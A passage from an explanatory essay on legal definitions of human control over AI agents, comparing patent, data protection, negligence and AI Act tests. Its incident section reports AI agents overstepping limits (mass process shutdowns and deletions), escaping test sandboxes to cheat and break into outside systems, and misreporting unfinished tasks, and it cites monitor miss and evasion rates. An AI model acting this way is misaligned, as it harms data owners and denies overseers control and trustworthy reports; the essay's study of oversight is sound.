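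Madeleine Clare Elish writes that such supervisors can become a "moral crumple zone" after an accident. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots stalled the plane. Elish argues that blaming the pilots obscured how years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

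The nearest human may still deserve blame. Vasquez, the test driver convicted after the Uber crash, was watching television. But Elish's idea is still a useful reminder that being in the right place doesn't mean a person could have prevented an accident. If the scientist approves a harmful command after 60 routine ones, evidence that most people in her position would have done the same makes it harder to call her careless. It also strengthens the case against her company, which could have foreseen that she would miss the command and chose to rely on her anyway.

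### What might work better

The evidence that better interfaces help people supervise agents is mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers eventually built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

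A 2026 trial with 72 doctors provides firm evidence that an interface can improve judgment. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, which gave deliberately wrong advice in three of six cases. Half also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. Because the traffic light indicated which cases needed closer checking, the trial also supports selective review, in which people concentrate on the cases most likely to be wrong. This approach depends on the other models detecting the mistake. If they all miss it, a green light could make the doctor less careful.

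Selective review can also mean asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 3 percent of requests to carry out a single action but 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed. People may disagree with plans more often, so the difference doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. But a person can at least discuss a plan and change it. Making rejection easy should also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes if doing so took extra effort.

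Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone's attention. A sandbox, for example, is an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach. Its main drawback is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability. This makes it tempting to give the agent broad access instead.

AI monitors have the strongest results. Anthropic also showed the 1,053 dangerous commands to an automated check, which blocked 89.0 percent of them. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 percent.

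Relying on a monitor alone is risky because one that catches 89 percent of dangerous commands still misses about one in nine. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the monitor with commands designed to evade it, and the monitor missed 7 percent of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. In sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was less common with the monitor than with manual approval (2.4 versus 6.3 percent). But users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

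In the experiment, the AI monitor was more than six times as effective as the person, but using one does not count as meaningful human involvement under the British definition. Excluding monitors makes sense if the aim is to give a job applicant a human decision, but much less sense if the aim is to stop an agent from deleting data.

### Two incidents from 2026

In August, Anthropic reported an internal incident in which Claude, during a long session, tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small units of software running on a computer cluster. Claude also queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The commands could be stopped because, according to Anthropic, an automated monitor flagged them before they ran.

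The other incident became public in July and ended worse. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* recounts how OpenAI's models left a secured test environment, used the internet to cheat on a test, and entered Hugging Face's internal systems. The limits set in advance failed to contain the models, and nobody stopped them before they got in. OpenAI responded with more isolated test environments and stricter requirements for its models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had hacked companies after someone mistakenly gave the agents internet access during tests. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a monitor that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit a test environment.

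A stop button is useful only if someone notices the problem soon enough. *"Rogue" AI Agents*, by the law firm Hunton, describes a reported case in which an agent under test carried on unauthorized activity for several days and got into accounts on separate services. That is plenty of time to stop an agent if someone is watching, or if a monitor alerts someone who can act.

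## How the legal tests compare, and which definitions courts and regulators may adopt

The evidence that people supervise agents poorly matters much more in some areas of law than in others. A company that has to show that a person considered each job applicant will lose its case if the approvals were given in a few seconds. But whether the scientist was watching usually doesn't matter when a supplier wants payment for reagents the agent ordered. The table applies the main tests to the laboratory example.

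| Area and legal question | What the person or company must have done, or been able to do | When | Who must prove it | Laboratory example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patents: who conceived the invention? | Formed a definite idea of everything in the claim | Before, during or after the run, but before applying | Whoever challenges the named inventor | Setting the goal isn't enough; recognizing the three molecules may not be either |
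| US copyright: who determined the expression? | Written, changed or arranged the words or code | Before or after the agent writes | Whoever claims the copyright | Nobody is the author of what the agent wrote alone |
| EU and UK data protection: was the decision solely automated? | Considered the applicant's case, with authority to change the outcome | Before the rejection takes effect | In practice, the company | Yes, for every rejection |
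| EU AI Act, from December 2027: can people oversee the system? | Been able to understand, monitor, override and stop it | Throughout the run, using features designed beforehand | The provider for the design, the deployer for its own arrangements | Rejections that go out at once probably fail |
| UK automated driving: who answers for the driving? | Taken over when the car demanded it | During the journey | The user-in-charge, if prosecutors charge her | The scientist has no similar protection |
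| Contract: must the company honor the order? | Put the agent to work | Before the order | The supplier proves the contract, the company any mistake | The company probably pays the mistaken price |
| Negligence: did the company take reasonable care? | Set sensible limits and acted on warnings | Before and during the run | The injured party | The company is probably at fault if the agent could delete the only copy |
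| EU product liability: was the product defective? | Nothing, since taking care is no defense | When the product goes on sale, and later for updates the maker controls | The injured person, sometimes with the help of presumptions | The partner gets nothing for its business data |

The burden of proof can matter as much as the test. If the company keeps no records of what the scientist did, that may help it in a patent case, because the challenger has to show that she wasn't the inventor. Missing records would hurt the company in a data protection case, because it needs evidence that somebody reviewed the applicants.

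### Responsible for the agent, but not the inventor

Suppose one court finds the drug company careless for letting the agent delete the partner's data, and another finds that no human conceived the agent's best molecule. The scientist and her company would then be liable for the deleted data but unable to patent the molecule. This may seem unfair, but the rulings are consistent because the first depends on whether the company was careless and the second on whether a human conceived the molecule.

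A patent is a reward for having an idea and disclosing it, so being in charge isn't enough to earn one. Negligence law determines who pays for a loss, and it makes sense to choose somebody who could have prevented it, whether or not they contributed any ideas. The head of a chemistry department, for example, is responsible for safety in every laboratory but doesn't invent what the chemists discover. Conversely, a consultant who designed the core of the molecule and left before the run could be an inventor without being responsible for the deleted files.

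Most of the results in the table depend on whether the law is about a specific output or decision, or about risk. Patent, copyright and data protection law are about a specific molecule, paragraph or rejection, so a person must have dealt with it individually. Negligence law and the AI Act are about risk, which a person can limit for a whole run without seeing any single action. Limits set in advance therefore help a great deal with the deleted data but hardly at all with the molecules.

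*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) starts from the principle that people can be held responsible for what they control, and warns that autonomous AI can break this link. This is a problem for regulated professions, whose rules assume that a human performs the work. But contract law and product liability can already hold a company responsible for an act that nobody there controlled.

The company might tell a patent court that the scientist closely directed the search, and tell the partner's lawyers that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Both statements could be true, because the first is about the chemistry and the second is about the agent's handling of files. The evidence may still cause the company trouble, because each opponent would quote the statement made to the other, and both would want the same log.

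### Approval of each consequential act

The strictest candidate definition would require a person to approve every act that matters before it takes effect. Data protection law comes close to this for decisions about people, and the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), Roff and Moyes took a similar view in the weapons debate, with a test that requires deliberative judgement over each engagement.

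Suppose an agent takes one action a second, or 3,600 an hour. If one action in a hundred is consequential and a proper review takes five minutes, each hour of operation requires three hours of human review. If only one in a thousand is consequential, each hour requires 18 minutes of review, which one person per shift could manage. The definition is therefore workable only if the list of consequential acts is short.

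The agent can keep working while it waits for approval. Nannini and colleagues propose software that traces which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and lets the others continue. The laboratory agent could hold a $4,000 order and go on screening molecules.

The strongest objection to this definition is that people stop reading what they approve. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and a far smaller share late in a session. A law that treats a person's approval as control would also make that person a "liability sponge", the legal scholar Fink's term, cited by Nannini and colleagues, for someone who absorbs the blame for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented.

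Approval also misses harm that builds up from small acts. In Baum and colleagues' example, the agent that handles a research-group head's correspondence might have a good reason for declining each meeting. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals fall mostly on them, and no single refusal would have looked consequential enough to send to the head for approval.

### Ability to intervene in time

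A looser definition would require only that somebody can step in before harm occurs. The AI Act's stop button, the British rules on taking over a self-driving car, and the looser British test for decisions by the intelligence services all work this way.

Whether an intervention comes in time depends on three quantities: the time needed to detect the problem (*d*), the time needed to respond (*r*) and the time until the harm becomes irreversible (*h*). The person has control only if

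*d* + *r* < *h*.

If a monitor raises the alarm after ten seconds and the person on call needs another five minutes to stop the agent, an agent that takes one action a second will have taken 310 actions by then. That may be fine if it is drafting letters, but not if it is deleting files. A company can shorten *r* by having the monitor pause the agent automatically, or lengthen *h* by keeping backups and delaying emails.

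*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) distinguishes interventions in continuous control from those in case-by-case decisions. For example, a driver might take over until the car has passed a construction site, while a warehouse manager might change the rule for which deliveries get priority. With a fast agent, changing a rule is usually better because it affects thousands of later actions.

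Under this definition, having the opportunity to intervene counts as much as using it, so a company could comply by providing a stop button even if nobody monitors the agent. Courts could partly fix this weakness by asking how quickly staff stopped the agent in tests with planted errors. Without such evidence, they would have little basis for deciding whether someone could have intervened in time.

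### Authority set and limited in advance

Under a third definition, a person has control if she decides beforehand what the agent may do and something enforces that decision. Contract law already attributes an agent's orders to the company that set it running, and a court hearing a negligence claim would probably examine the agent's permissions before its supervision. This form of control can keep up with a fast agent, because software can check a spending limit thousands of times an hour.

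*Anticipatory oversight.* The most developed philosophical version comes from Baum and colleagues. The person writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the laboratory it might include

- purposes, such as finding a molecule that blocks a certain protein;
- boundaries on authority, such as permission to read the partner's files but not delete them;
- considerations for cases that the rules don't settle, such as giving unusual careers a fair hearing;
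- triggers for asking a human, such as a price 20 percent above the last order.

She then inspects what the agent did over many actions, revises the agenda and runs the agent again. Baum and colleagues set three conditions for the technology. The agent must be able to represent reasons and exceptions rather than just a flat list of rules, she must be able to check its records against the agenda, and her changes must take effect quickly and reliably. They suspect that current agents fall short, and cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. They argue that companies should postpone using high-risk agents that can't meet the conditions.

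They think their approach is compatible with the AI Act's oversight rules, but leave open whether a deployment that failed their conditions would also break the law. They also acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control, where everyone completes the paperwork and nobody changes what the agent does. Their account of responsibility covers one person supervising agents, but not several people sharing oversight or an institution in charge. That is a serious gap for legal purposes, since most deployers are companies.

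*Machine-readable limits.* *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning such limits into legal documents that software can apply. An independent registry would link each agent to a person or company responsible for it. The agent's mandate would pair ordinary legal language with code. Before each act, a checker outside the agent would compare the act with the mandate and allow it, deny it or send it to the responsible person. If the checker lacked necessary information, it would forward the act to a central system. A sub-agent could never have more authority than the agent that created it.

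Blycha and colleagues describe this as judgment written in advance, and compare it to an investor who fixes the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The responsible person would see only the cases that the mandate doesn't settle. If too many cases reached her, the system would narrow the agent's powers or require a second approver.

The scheme has the same limits as any written rule. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes both checks by staying below a price ceiling and dealing only with approved customers, but misleads those customers about its prices. Another AI system could judge whether a message is misleading, but the control would then depend on that system's judgment. The scheme also can't ensure that a person who receives a difficult case thinks about it properly. Simulations comparing the scheme with existing controls are under way but have produced no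 results yet, so it remains an unproven design.

The hardest problem with authority granted in advance is that it can become outdated. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* warns that authority checked when it is granted may have changed by the time the agent acts. If the scientist leaves the company on day 40, or the partner withdraws its consent on day 50, the agent's password may still work on day 60. The foundation wants standards under which software checks, each time the agent acts, whether the person behind the agent could still redirect or revoke it. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly finds that a single permission prompt at setup does little once an agent acts over time.

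*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) goes further and argues that fixed, compliance-based rules fail once agents exercise judgment at machine speed. This seems too broad, since an agent can follow a ban on deleting a partner's files at any speed and without judgment. The argument is much stronger when an agent decides which applicants deserve a job, because the scientist can't write down everything that should count.

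### Responsibility without a control test

Lawmakers could also decide who pays for damage without testing for control, as contract law and product liability largely do already. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports a recent German ruling that takes this approach to Google's AI Overviews. Under the ruling, the company that designs, trains, operates and manages an AI system is liable for damage caused by new statements the system produces that don't appear directly in its sources.

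Such a rule works the same however many actions an agent takes, because nobody has to show who was watching. It also gives the company a financial reason to supervise well. But it can't give a rejected applicant a human decision, which is what data protection law is for, and it doesn't specify how much supervision is enough.

### Liability by level of autonomy

Interface's 2025 five-level scheme keeps a control test but applies it to the type of agent rather than to each act. As in British law on self-driving cars, liability moves away from the user as the user loses control. Interface suggests that strict liability might suit level 5, where agents have very open access and humans have few opportunities to oversee them. Whether it suits level 4 could depend on built-in checks, such as approval of plans and payments.

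The scheme works at high speed because the level is set for a whole deployment rather than for each action. But the laboratory agent might screen molecules at level 5 and place orders at level 3, and there is no agreed way to measure the levels. Interface also notes that shifting all liability to the developer would encourage careless use, so it favors leaving some liability with both developers and users.

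*Acting with AI* gives nearly the opposite answer in one common situation. If a product offers a meaningful way to review the agent's work and the user knowingly switches to autonomous mode, the user has authorized the reduced control, and the switch would count against them. Under Interface's scheme, a higher level of autonomy moves liability towards the developer.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the law considers who chose to let the agent act autonomously. The developer should bear more of the loss if it sold an agent with no way to review its work, and the customer should bear more if she turned off good controls.

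### Sidney's institutional test

The other candidates mostly concern what one person did. In *Who Can Stop the Machine?*, the attorney Arthur Sidney instead treats control as a property of an institution (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?*, 2026). He requires a responsible person or body to receive relevant information, have authority over the particular function, have the practical and technical means to intervene, and keep these abilities as systems and suppliers change. His Institutional Authority Test has six parts, which might raise questions like these about the laboratory.

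| Part of the test | A possible question for the drug company |
|---|---|
| Authority | Who may decide that an agent hired to find molecules can also reject applicants? |
| Intervention authority | Can the scientist stop the run without first asking her director? |
| Accountability | Who has to explain the deleted data to the partner? |
| Runtime governance | Who is on duty at 3 a.m. on day 41? |
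| Coordination | If the developer replaces the model, who at the company finds out? |
| Public legitimacy | Can rejected applicants learn who was responsible and object? |

Sidney accepts that several people or organizations may share authority, provided a traceable path leads from evidence to a decision to an enforceable action. He also describes "authority drift", in which practical power gradually passes to an AI system or an outside supplier without anyone deciding to give it up. The laboratory could drift this way if the scientist read the weekly summaries less and less carefully.

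The nearest existing law is the AI Act's requirement that deployers ensure overseers have competence, training, authority and support. Blycha and colleagues point out that company law is similar in places, since directors must maintain systems that report serious risks to the board. An institution is better placed than a single scientist to oversee thousands of actions an hour, because it can combine permissions, automated monitors and people working in shifts.

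However, six broad headings are hard to turn into a verdict. A judge would need to know whether a company that does well on five and badly on one has control. A large company could also produce an organization chart and a policy for every heading while nobody watches the agent. The test seems more useful for finding gaps than as a threshold, though a court could make it stricter by asking for an example of somebody using their authority to stop an agent.

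### Forecasts of where a definition will come from

A patent lawsuit could produce the first American ruling on an agent's invention, but the ruling probably won't define control. The judge would have to decide whether the scientist conceived the molecule, and could do that without addressing her ability to stop the agent.

A negligence case is more likely to examine supervision directly, but it may provide little general guidance, because many cases settle and a jury can find a company careless without explaining what would have been enough. Blycha and colleagues point to *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, which the state filed on 16 November 2026. California alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A ruling could help define adequate monitoring by a developer, but the drug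 company would learn less from it about its own weekly summaries.

Technical standards could matter in court even though they are voluntary. Interface notes that courts look at industry standards, research and official guidance when they decide what reasonable care requires. A standard that recommends backups and a ten-minute response time could therefore be used as evidence of carelessness against a company that has neither. However, Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement in setting standards could weaken the constraints on agents. A more basic problem, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, is that writers on meaningful human control have not supplied a scored measure with a threshold that can be tested against a legal standard.

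Legislators could act faster than courts. A British minister can already define meaningful human involvement more precisely in regulations, with Parliament's approval. Australia has announced mandatory standards for AI, with legislation expected in early 2027, according to Blycha and colleagues. But a statute written for all agents may just repeat words such as "appropriate" and "effective", for the same reason the weapons talks did.

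A usable definition will most likely appear first in a regulator's code or a technical standard for one kind of decision, probably hiring or payments. Courts would probably then borrow parts of it in negligence cases. The definition will probably combine advance limits for routine acts, human approval for a short list of irreversible or serious acts, and some evidence that the approval works. A general statute with a single numerical threshold seems unlikely before 2030, though legislators sometimes act quickly after a major accident.

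### Whether one definition would help

A single test would save money for a company that uses one agent for research, purchasing and hiring. Developers could build one set of controls, and courts in one field could learn from decisions in another. Different tests also make it easy to misuse evidence, for example by presenting a sound spending limit as proof that a person considered the job applicants.

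A single threshold would nevertheless produce strange results. If setting limits in advance counted as meaningful control in every area of law, the scientist would become the inventor of molecules she had never thought of, and applicants whose résumés nobody read would lose their protection against solely automated decisions. If meaningful control always required a person to consider each case, the scientist would have to look at ten million molecules, most of which are of no interest.

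Fields of law could instead share records and vocabulary. A common log might show who set each limit, who saw which result and when, and what they could still have changed. A patent court could use it to check when a scientist first had the idea of a molecule, and a data protection regulator to check whether anyone opened an applicant's file. They would, and should, reach different conclusions from the same facts, because an inventor and a rejected applicant need different things from the law.
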